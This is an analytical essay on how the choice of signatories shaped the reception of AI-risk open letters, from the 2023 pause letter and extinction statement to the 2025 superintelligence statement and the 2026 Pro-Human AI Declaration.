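| Junk | Different types of interests | Policy matches the coalition's aims | Helps on busy issues, hurts on quiet ones |
| Lorenz | Different industries and causes | A committee considers the bill | Helps, especially under divided government |
| Dwidar | Different types of organisation, or both parties | The final rule shares the comment's wording | Only the first kind helps |
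| Cohen and colleagues | Number and variety of letter writers | The bill passes committee | Helps |

Studies disagree about whether larger coalitions do better. Cohen and colleagues cite work by Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues on nearly 100,000 letters between members of Congress, which found that bills with more endorsements from interest groups were more likely to pass. Lorenz found that larger coalitions did worse than smaller ones that were alike in other respects, including diversity. A simple count of endorsements, by contrast, also rises when new kinds of supporters join. The California index doesn't isolate size either, because it combines the number of letter writers with their variety. On this evidence, a tenth computer scientist probably adds less to a letter than the first trade union does.

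For a letter signed by both Bannon and Rice, the more important disagreement is about partisanship. Dwidar's result suggests that signatures from both parties bring no special benefit. But agency officials, unlike legislators, don't need votes to finalise a rule. Lorenz's finding about divided government suggests that broad support is most valuable when both parties have to agree. However, Lorenz measured the variety of interests, not parties, so the study can't show that a Republican signatory wins Republican votes.

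All four studies also compare coalitions that formed on their own. A bill that is likely to pass may attract varied supporters who want to share the credit, and a moderate proposal is easier for both a company and a charity to support. Either would make diversity look more effective than it is. Dwidar's measure also suits detailed comments better than open letters. Agencies sometimes copy a recommended phrase into a rule, but a one-sentence warning about extinction contains little they could copy.

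Allies can be diverse without being discredited. Sony and the ACLU, for example, have different interests, but officials can respect both. The coalition studies support recruiting unions, churches and businesses for a letter on AI, which is now a busy issue. They offer much less evidence on recruiting someone whom half of the legislature strongly dislikes.

### One endorser and a list of names

Almost all experiments on endorsers attach a policy to one person or organisation. A letter may have hundreds of signatories, and nobody knows how their effects combine. The effects might add up, readers might form an average impression, or the most extreme name might dominate. Two people who usually oppose each other might have an effect by both signing that neither would have alone, because their agreement is surprising.

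The press makes the problem harder because reporters name few signatories and usually choose people whom readers have heard of. A notorious signatory may therefore appear in nearly all stories about a letter. If reporters instead chose three names at random from a list of 100, that person would appear in 3% of stories.

Experiments with one endorser may predict reactions to news coverage of a letter better than reactions to the letter itself, because coverage can leave out signatories. The Semafor item on the superintelligence statement named Bannon but not Rice. A Democrat who read only that item was in a similar position to the participants in Nicholson's study who heard about McCain but not Obama, though the mention of Prince Harry and will.i.am may have reassured her that the cause wasn't purely Republican. Organisers who want credit for a cross-party alliance should make it hard for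 reporters to mention one side without the other.

Experiments on coalitions tend to treat each coalition as a unit. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that legislators and their staff save effort by judging a coalition's credibility instead of its claims. Its experiment, with congressional staffers in Washington, compared credible coalitions with non-credible ones. It did not test the effect of adding one disreputable member to an otherwise credible coalition.

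Organisers need an experiment that keeps the text of a letter fixed and changes only the names. One group would see respected scientists, a second the same scientists with Bannon, a third the scientists with Rice, and a fourth the scientists with both. Comparing the fourth group with the others would show whether adding Rice cancels any harm Bannon does among Democrats, and whether adding Bannon cancels any harm Rice does among Republicans. Researchers could then repeat the test with short news stories in place of the full lists.

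The experiment would need about 1,570 people per party for each version, or roughly 12,500 across the four versions, to reliably detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations within each party. That is slightly fewer than Afrouzi and colleagues recruited. The experimenters should also ask participants whether they would sign the letter themselves, and include some AI researchers, whose reasons for refusing may be quite different from the public's.

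## The two letters of 2023: the call for a pause and the statement on extinction

Nobody has run such an experiment on a real AI letter, but two nonprofits came close by accident in the spring of 2023, when they published letters about the same danger within ten weeks of each other. The letters had quite different leading signatories. Musk signed the first, which asked for a pause in AI development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the second, a single sentence about extinction, but Musk did not.

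Musk did not sign the second letter, but the two letters differed in too many other ways to attribute its success with company heads to his absence. A few people who responded to both did hint at what had bothered them.

### The pause letter and its list of names

The Future of Life Institute dated its letter 22 March 2023 and made it public a week later. In it, the institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all the key companies, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. The institute also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI output, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter gave no method for verifying the pause, and a potential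 signatory could find plenty to disagree with among so many demands.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Everyone else first heard of the letter when asked to sign it. Struckman and Kupiec report that the institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before publication. Members of the public could sign through a web form.

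Somebody shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters almost immediately began adding names through the form. Gorrell, in *Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, reported that the names of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates appeared at the top of the list. Altman seemed to be calling on his own company to stop work. Anthony Aguirre, then the institute's vice-president, said that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's turned up near the top.

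Other false signatories included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*. LeCun opposed the letter. A reader commenting under *FLI open letter* on the web forum LessWrong noticed that Xi's entry misspelled "People's Republic". The institute stopped displaying new names until its checks caught up, and said it had directly verified the names near the top of the list.

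Fake names make genuine ones less informative. Several people working in AI told Gorrell that they "didn't trust any of it". In the earlier example, a scientist would sign with probability 0.6 if the letter was right and 0.2 if it was wrong, so her name raised a reader's probability that the letter was right from 0.5 to 0.75. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that a prankster would enter her name, whatever she does. Her name then appears with probability

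1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.68

if the letter is right, and

1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36

if it is wrong. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.9, and the reader's probability rises only to 0.65. A respected scientist's name loses value in this way even if none of the fake names is discredited.

The damage was probably short-lived for the best-known signatories. A Reuters reporter confirmed that Musk had signed, and Tegmark vouched for Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The Future of Life Institute now checks every signature on its open letters by email, filters out duplicates and has a staff member review the names. It marks a signature as verified only if it has contacted the person directly or found a public declaration.

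Published signature counts for the pause letter differ. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatories at launch, and the Future of Life Institute reported 27,565 on 5 May. Struckman and Kupiec put the total at more than 50,000 that same spring, possibly because they included names that the institute had not yet checked. The institute displayed 33,705 signatures in February 2026 but only 31,810 later that year, perhaps because it had cleaned up the list. The best estimate of the final count is therefore a little under 32,000, and most of the signatories are unknown to readers.

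### How Musk's name came to stand for the letter

Musk was fourth on the institute's list of prominent signatories, after Bengio, Russell and Bart Selman, a former president of the main American association for AI research. But several headlines named only him: ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023), The Star's *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics* (2023) and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Six months later, The Guardian (2023) singled out Musk and Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, from more than 30,000 signatories.

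These headlines show how a signatory who had no part in writing a letter can come to look like its author. This is more damaging than ordinary guilt by association, because readers may then see the other signatories as his supporters rather than as people who reached the same conclusion independently. But a handful of headlines can't show what share of the coverage led with Musk.

Critics distrusted the letter because Elon Musk had a commercial interest in a pause, which would hold back OpenAI, and a financial connection with the organisers. Inquirer Technology's *Elon Musk Open Letter Urges Pause On AI* mentioned rumours from February that he was planning a rival to ChatGPT, and he founded an AI company, xAI, that year. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. Reuters corrected an earlier version of its story that had called the foundation the primary donor.

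The third complaint was hypocrisy. The letter warned that machines could flood the world with "propaganda and untruth". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, told Reuters it was "pretty rich" for Musk to sign it, given reports that misinformation on Twitter had increased since he bought the company. Twitter was also about to charge researchers for access to its data, which she said had already affected her laboratory's work.

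Tegmark called the idea that Musk was trying to slow down the competition "quite hilarious", and said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that it was not about one company. This is a good reply to the claim that the letter was Musk's project. It doesn't show that Musk's motives were pure, but they needn't be. A reader who thinks Musk would have signed anything that slowed OpenAI can ignore his signature and look at Bengio's. Musk's donations are harder to dismiss, because they went to the organisation that wrote the letter. OpenAI's lawyers later pursued similar suspicions about other critics of the company.

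### Why people signed a text they disagreed with

Few of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec contacted expected a pause, and few agreed with everything in the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Another signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

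Baeza-Yates's reason for signing is one of the few pieces of direct evidence on how signatories attract others. He thought the request was mistaken, but he signed because he knew that "given the main signatories", the letter could have a public impact. He didn't say whether he meant Musk, Bengio or both.

Most of the interviewees did not share the more apocalyptic fears in the letter either. They worried about misinformation, job losses, people becoming attached to chatbots, and a few companies gaining too much power. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry about the treatment of Kenyan content moderators, who had to look at disturbing material for low pay and without psychological support. But the interviewees all agreed that companies were developing AI too fast.

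Struckman and Kupiec set out to interview signatories, so they could not learn how many people Musk's name had put off. None of their interviewees complained about him, but we would expect that whether he deterred nobody or thousands.

### A more extreme demand on the same day

On the day the letter came out, *TIME* published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he had not signed because the letter understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it". He added that he respected the signatories and that a six-month pause would be better than nothing.

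Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that countries with nuclear weapons should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent such runs. His agenda, though not his tactics, now made him a radical flank to the letter.

The letter was well placed to look moderate beside Eliezer Yudkowsky's demand. He had publicly declined to sign it, and both his demand and the letter's concerned how long companies should stop. But opponents had one easy way to link him to the letter, because Nate Soares, the executive director of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had signed it.

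The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both demands at the White House. In the transcript, The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he began with the letter, asking whether the government would regulate AI, as "one thousand of the world's smartest people" wanted. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, already dealt with many of the letter's concerns, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

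Doocy then quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asks Jean-Pierre whether she agrees that this does not sound good. She laughs along with the room and compliments him on his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy says. "But is it?" She mentions the comprehensive process again and says, "We have seen the letter. We understand what their concerns are."

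The press secretary's position was the same before and after Yudkowsky's name came up. She didn't call the letter the sensible alternative, as she might have if he had made it look moderate to her, or laugh it off too, as she might have if he had discredited it. She did answer a question about Yudkowsky by talking about the letter, as if he had signed it, which is a small sign of assimilation. But a press secretary with nothing to announce will repeat a prepared line whatever the question, so the exchange reveals little about what officials thought.

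Journalists distinguished the two demands more carefully. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reported that Yudkowsky "would go further" than Musk and the other signatories, and Business Insider presented his article as a response to the letter. Readers of either article could see that the letter was the milder option. But Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, put the laughter and the prediction of universal death in the headline. Anyone who read only the headline would have learned that somebody had said something outlandish about AI, and nothing about audits or liability.

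Yudkowsky's article also caused disagreement among people who shared his concerns. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one reader was glad the warning had reached the White House and compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians ignore an approaching comet. Another was alarmed that a prominent member of the community was asking governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers.

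### The statement on extinction

The Center for AI Safety published its statement on 30 May. It read in full, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Hendrycks kept it to 22 words because a longer text could bury the message and "people might object to small details".

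The Center for AI Safety had taken the statement to eminent scientists first and to the companies afterwards. Members of the public could sign through a form on its website, where signers must confirm their identity by email and are told that their name will appear after a short delay. A LessWrong reader had recommended a similar precaution for the pause letter, arguing that a delay of a day or two was worth it if people could then trust the names.

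Altman and Gates, whose names pranksters had added to the pause letter, did sign this one. So did Hinton, Bengio, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and the musician Grimes. Bill McKibben, the climate campaigner, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might address one of these problems in time. Musk and Wozniak were missing, as was everyone at Meta, and the center made a point of mentioning Meta's absence in its press release. Two Meta employees appear on a later version of the list, along with two co-founders of Musk's xAI.

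Yudkowsky also signed the extinction statement, which asked for nothing specific. Two months earlier, he had refused to sign the pause letter because it asked for too little. He had been a radical flank of that letter, and he was now an extreme co-signatory of the statement, alongside the head of OpenAI. There is little sign that this hurt the statement. Meyer named eight of the several hundred signatories on the day of its launch, and Yudkowsky was not among them.

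At least 30 of the roughly 110 people whom the Future of Life Institute listed as prominent signatories of the pause letter also signed the statement on extinction. One was Moshe Vardi, who had disagreed with almost every line of the pause letter and had told Struckman and Kupiec that "Doomsday is not upon us".

### Why Altman signed the second letter

Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer remarks that the 22-word extinction statement can hardly contain more nuance, so this criticism cannot fully explain why Altman signed it. Meyer infers that Altman signed because the statement made the technology sound powerful without committing the companies to anything. Altman did not say this, but it is plausible, since the pause letter would have required OpenAI to stop training its next model.

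Altman may also have disliked joining Musk, with whom he had founded OpenAI before they fell out. But as head of OpenAI, he would almost certainly have refused to sign the pause letter even if Musk had not been involved.

A reader should learn less from Altman's signature than from that of the executive in the earlier example, whose company would lose money, because the statement contained no policy and Altman gave up much less by signing. Signing still carried some risk, because a chief executive who compares his industry's dangers to nuclear war invites governments to treat it like the nuclear industry. His signature was therefore some evidence that he took the danger seriously, but almost no evidence of what he would accept to reduce it.

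### The critics and the replies

The most common objection to both letters was that they drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of language models, and three of its authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, promptly criticised the letter. Bender called some of its claims "unhinged". Mitchell told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. She also found it unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

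Tegmark answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper only meant that its authors supported the particular sentence citing it. In its published answers, the Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among the harms that concerned it, and said it supported the EU's AI law and other measures against them. It suggested using the total computation in a training run to decide whether a system was "more powerful".

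These replies show that the institute cared about present harms, but not that its letter helped with them. Mitchell's complaint was about priorities, and a letter warning of a threat to civilisation will probably draw more coverage to that threat than to biased hiring software. But Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest that the critics were closer to many of the signatories than either side's public statements implied. Winfield's anger about Kenyan moderators, for example, would have fitted into an article against the letter.

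Critics also suspected that companies were talking about catastrophe to get rules that suited them. They were more suspicious of the extinction statement because company heads had signed it. Two weeks earlier, Altman had suggested to a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. A rich company can afford to apply for a licence more easily than a new competitor can, so established firms may gain from rules that seem to restrain them.

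The statement did not propose licensing or any other rule, and most of its academic signatories had nothing to gain from such rules. Hinton had just left Google, which made it easier for him to criticise the industry. But a company with other motives can still benefit from a sincere warning, and because the statement was vague, the companies could later say which policies it supported.

Critics said that the pause letter, which Musk signed, would hurt OpenAI to benefit its rivals, and that the extinction statement, which Altman signed, would protect OpenAI from them. Both criticisms were based on who had signed, which suggests that a disliked executive can damage a letter whether he runs OpenAI or competes with it.

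The Center for Data Innovation, a group backed by Google, Cisco and eBay, warned that the pause would let China gain an advantage, according to ITIF's copy of the news story. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. If that is true, it also weakens the charge that Musk would have benefited much. The same reasoning would not apply to a moratorium as long as the one Yudkowsky wanted.

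### What governments did

The pause letter failed by its most obvious test. A year later, Aguirre (2024) admitted in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up.

Some official bodies did respond within days. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, urged governments to adopt its existing ethical framework for AI, and the Future of Life Institute says UNESCO used the letter to do so. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT models. Its president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter, so the complaint shows that a signatory followed up his own demand, not that the letter persuaded someone new.

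In September, the Future of Life Institute claimed more for the letter. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) lists a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing public concern. A year after the letter, Aguirre added President Biden's executive order on AI and the first global summit on AI safety, where 28 countries signed a declaration.

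All of this happened after the letter, but much of it might have happened anyway. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021, and ChatGPT was already worrying politicians when the letter appeared. The letter gave a reporter a reason to question Jean-Pierre at the briefing, but her answer was about a process that had begun the previous year. The letter may also have sped things up.

The extinction statement's clearest official success came that September, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament. Unlike the pause letter, it was short enough to read out in full in a few seconds. Her speech shows that the statement was useful to a politician who wanted to sound serious about AI, but not which signatories had impressed her or whether they changed any policy.

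The credit is also hard to divide between the letters. Altman's Senate testimony came before the statement, so the statement can't have caused it. Biden's order and the summit came after both letters, but by then the letters' influence had mixed with that of everything else that had happened in AI that year.

### What the comparison can reveal about names

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
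|---|---|---|
| Made public | 29 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words |
| Request | A six-month halt and a long list of new rules | That the world treat the risk as a priority |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed |
| Musk | Signed | Did not sign |
| Hinton | Still at Google | Had left Google |

The letters also had different aims. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the center's own statement as an attempt to establish consensus about the risks, whereas the pause letter called for action.

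Suppose that 100 more company employees signed the statement than signed the pause letter. (The figure is invented.) That difference is the sum of several effects:

100 = demand + length + timing + names.

The pause letter's demand might account for all of the difference in how the two letters were received, and its signatories for none. Or the signatories might account for 60% of the difference and everything else for 40%. Comparing two letters gives only the total difference, so it can't separate these explanations, a problem researchers call confounding. Nobody wrote a third letter with Musk's name and the Center for AI Safety's sentence, which would have helped a great deal in telling them apart.

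The effects aren't even separate, because the text partly determines who signs it. The center could get Altman's name only with a demand he could accept. So even a perfect measure of how much the company heads' names helped the statement would leave out what the center gave up to get them, since the text didn't ask their companies to do anything.

Individual reactions are more informative than the totals. Bender attacked both letters for much the same reason, so Musk's absence from the second did not win her over. Altman's stated objection to the first letter was about its content. According to Meyer, Hinton avoided criticising any company while he worked at Google, which could explain why he did not sign the first letter, Musk's involvement aside. When the pause letter came out, nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had signed it, Loizos observed in *1,100+ notable signatories just signed an open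 letter*. Some engineers at Google and Meta had, so Musk's name evidently did not deter everyone in the industry.

Dori-Hacohen had objected to the pause letter's use of her research and had mocked Musk for signing it, but she signed the extinction statement. Musk's absence from the statement may not explain her decision, because the two letters also differed in content. The pause letter was mainly about systems more powerful than GPT-4, while the statement didn't specify what kind of AI might cause extinction. Signing it was therefore consistent with her earlier argument that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to make nuclear war and other existential threats more likely.

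The text seems to have mattered more than Musk to the people who gave their reasons. But they are a small and unusual group, and some may have preferred to give a respectable technical objection rather than admit that they didn't want to be seen with him. Hendrycks worried that people would object to small details, and they can object to names as well. An organiser can shorten a text far more easily than he can find out which signatory a professor dislikes when the professor gives no reason.

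## Letters that recruited across left and right: 2025 and 2026

In 2023, a single divisive signatory dominated the headlines about the Future of Life Institute's letter. For its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, the institute deliberately sought divisive signatories and people who distrust one another. It did so again in March 2026 for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which contains 33 principles. The institute worked out the declaration with unions, religious groups and campaigners, partly at a private meeting in New Orleans.

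### A sentence with two conditions

The statement's signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". In a preamble, the Future of Life Institute acknowledges the benefits of AI tools and lists fears that range from economic obsolescence to human extinction. It says it wants to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a blog post by a supporter, places the demand between those of the two 2023 letters. The demand is more prescriptive than the extinction statement, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building ordinary AI.

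The institute did not say who would certify the scientific consensus or how to measure public buy-in. This vagueness made it easier for people with different hopes to sign. In Hardin's press release, Bengio discusses what scientists must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests they might one day succeed. The actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence "a frontier too far". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter, calls creating such machines immoral and "completely unnecessary".

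All three could sign the same sentence in 2025. But if scientists ever agreed that superintelligence was safe, Bengio would presumably have much less reason to oppose it, while Moore would still think it immoral. Only the condition about public support would then keep them in agreement.

The signatories also disagreed about what to call their demand. Stuart Russell described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but most news outlets called it a ban.

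### Signatories and people quoted without signing

The scientists included Bengio, Hinton and Russell. Susan Rice had worked in national security, as had Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. Bannon and Beck came from conservative media. American evangelicals signed, and so did Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI. Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, also signed.

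O'Brien (2025) reported in the Associated Press article *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that the institute included Bannon and Beck to appeal to Trump's movement. This was a sensible choice of audience, since Republicans controlled the federal government and White House staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. The choice also fits the research on endorsements, which suggests that a surprising endorser is most persuasive among people who already trust him. The ten names shown first on the statement's website began with Bengio, Hinton and Russell. Rice, Mullen and Joe Crowley, a former Democratic congressman, came directly after Bannon and Beck.

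Max Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the heads of all the major US AI developers without expecting them to sign. He sympathised with them because he thought competition gave them little choice but to continue. He wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in.

The institute quoted some of the industry's leaders on the statement's website anyway. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* lists five people quoted there who hadn't signed: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar. The article also cites a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

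Organisers can benefit from quoting someone who has not signed. A warning from someone who profits from AI is fairly good evidence of danger, and quoting them doesn't make them an ally of the signatories. But they may have changed their mind since saying it, and they may believe AI is dangerous without supporting a prohibition.

### What the press did with the names

Of eight headlines about the statement, four named Prince Harry or Meghan, and three of those four also named Bannon. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named a scientist alongside the prince. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also mentioned a friar, the Pope's advisor. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* led with the scientists. The other three headlines named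 nobody.

None of the eight headlines presented the statement as Bannon's project, whereas several headlines in 2023 had named only Musk. Every headline that named Bannon also named one of the Sussexes. A mixed list may therefore keep a letter from looking like the work of its most notorious signatory, though eight headlines are a small, non-random sample.

Rice appeared in none of the eight headlines, so people who read no further missed the pairing the institute was proudest of, Rice and Bannon. The articles by O'Brien, Gizmodo and Transformer mentioned both, as did CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*. Semafor named only Bannon.

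Some reporters treated the breadth of the list as a strength. CyberScoop took it as a sign of mainstream concern, and Transformer, which disclosed that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher, wrote of a "growing coalition". Others found it funny or strange. Gizmodo called the signatories "ragtag", and Futurism's *Steves Unite* described a "staggeringly idiosyncratic array". The Verge titled its article *A laundry list of public figures signed a new call*.

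Being a curiosity may not hurt a letter much, since an unlikely alliance can be good evidence. But readers may have concluded that the institute was collecting celebrities, and the articles don't show how readers reacted.

### Objections to the demand

The best-documented objections were to the statement's text. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the White House earlier that year, called it counterproductive and silly. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* recounts Ball's argument that without global coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, while coordination would require an organisation powerful enough to stop everyone, which Ball thought would be worse. Signing the statement did not require people to choose between these outcomes.

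Tegmark replied that campaigners had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement. Tegmark's comparison is a good response to anyone who thinks a demand must come with a finished plan, but it does little to address Ball's main worry, that every workable plan would be dangerous.

Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. He objected to the "until proven safe" part because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, because he had supposed that the authors included the conditions to win over people like Ball. The blog post expresses doubt that Ball would have stayed silent about an unconditional ban, but the exchange shows that organisers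 can soften a demand and still fail to please the critics they had in mind.

Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. That made the demand sound more extreme than it was, since the signatories had objected only to superintelligence. According to the blog post, opponents had used the 2023 pause letter in the same way for years, to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI. The post's author had declined to sign the pause letter but had been glad it existed, and now considered that a mistake. This is only one supporter's judgement, but it clearly describes one letter acting as a negative radical flank for others.

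Campaigners with more radical views were more willing to compromise than in 2023. Nate Soares would have written a different statement, but he signed this one to avoid quarrelling over small differences. A commenter on the blog post had also signed, despite wanting to prohibit human-level AI as well.

Neither Ball nor Krishnan seems to have complained about Bannon, but Bannon's signature didn't win Krishnan over either. Other officials had already taken positions. Transformer reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had recently dismissed AI's existential risk, and that Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the week before. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, was friendlier and said that policymakers "must consider the potential danger of artificial superintelligence", but he did not call for prohibiting it in that comment.

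### The New Orleans meeting

For its next text, the institute brought the unlikely allies together before it had a finished document for them to sign. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that about 90 people met at a Marriott in New Orleans, and that none knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Nguyen places the meeting in early January 2026, but the original document of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is dated 26–28 January.

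The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who was there. The institute has kept the attendance list private, but the meeting's web page, which carries a draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, includes biographies of people from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Bannon's *War Room*, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for AI Safety and Pause AI's US organisation, though they may not all have attended.

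Secrecy probably made it easier to gather such a group, whatever the organisers' reasons for it. A union official couldn't refuse to come because of the conservative broadcasters if she didn't know they were invited. Once there, she could judge them by their views on AI. But secrecy also hides the most relevant evidence on whether divisive allies put people off, because anyone who decided not to sign after seeing the other guests could leave without explaining why.

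The drafting had begun earlier. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for *War Room*, told Nguyen that Tegmark had invited him to New Orleans and to a smaller trial meeting in Manhattan. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, had spent months talking with Tegmark. She missed the New Orleans meeting but helped draft the text. Hardin says that participants wrote the declaration in several workshops and finalised it after the coalition met in New Orleans to ratify it.

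In *Keep the Future Human* (Richardson), the communications director of the G20 Interfaith Forum, one of the signatory organisations, describes the discussions. Aguirre opened by calling for a declaration by the end of the meeting. Participants then discussed whether AI would concentrate wealth and power, whether it would erode human dignity, and how it would affect freedom and privacy. These subjects closely match three of the declaration's five headings. The institute wrote the preamble, and the wording is the same in the published version. So the coalition helped to write the principles, but the organisers had considerable influence over the result.

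According to Nguyen, 94% of the 90 attendees approved of even the least popular position in the declaration. Allen was surprised by how quickly everyone agreed that, for example, AI shouldn't have legal personhood or exploit children's emotional attachment for profit. The figure is weaker evidence that left and right agree about AI in general, because Tegmark chose the attendees and the drafters chose the questions.

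The institute did not invite anyone from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, called this "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen corporate interests dominate other meetings. The institute had taken the opposite approach in 2017 at a conference in Asilomar, California, where it produced 23 principles for AI that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed. By 2026, it was willing to do without company heads as allies, but it welcomed a former *War Room* correspondent.

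### Thirty-three principles and 313 organisations

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* includes principles for almost every faction, such as family bonds and religious practice for conservatives, and monopolies and shared prosperity for progressives. Its section on keeping humans in charge includes a near copy of the superintelligence statement, with the same two conditions. An organisation that joined to protect children has therefore also endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence.

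The commitment may be fairly loose, though. In the New Orleans draft, signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles. Many of the principles are also hard to oppose, such as the one that AI must be transparent and accountable. A few are much more specific, including the one on criminal penalties for executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

Pause AI, known for its protests, signed alongside the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour organisation, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. An opponent could use this to link the established organisations to the protesters. But few readers will have noticed, since Pause AI is one of 313 organisations and neither Hardin nor Nguyen mentioned it among the supporters.

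The Verge first reported, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, that the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, had signed. It then corrected Nguyen's article to name the Tech Institute, a separate body. The mistake was small compared with the fake signatures of 2023, but a union may care a good deal about appearing to have joined a coalition with Bannon.

The Tech Institute also published a supplemental statement. It supported "the spirit" of the principles, then added that work is essential to human dignity and called for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. It also stressed the technology's limitations and rejected the idea that its adoption is inevitable. A supplemental statement can let a signatory keep some of the independence that people usually give up when they sign a joint text. This one recorded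 the Tech Institute's own reasons, which differ from Bannon's.

The declaration has also gained an ally, Suleyman, from the industry that its organisers had excluded. Its website now lists Bengio, Bannon, Rice and Suleyman ahead of 904 others. In October, the institute had quoted Suleyman among the non-signatories. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), published that December, reported that he was determined to build a superintelligence "aligned with human interests" but promised to stop if it might "run away from us".

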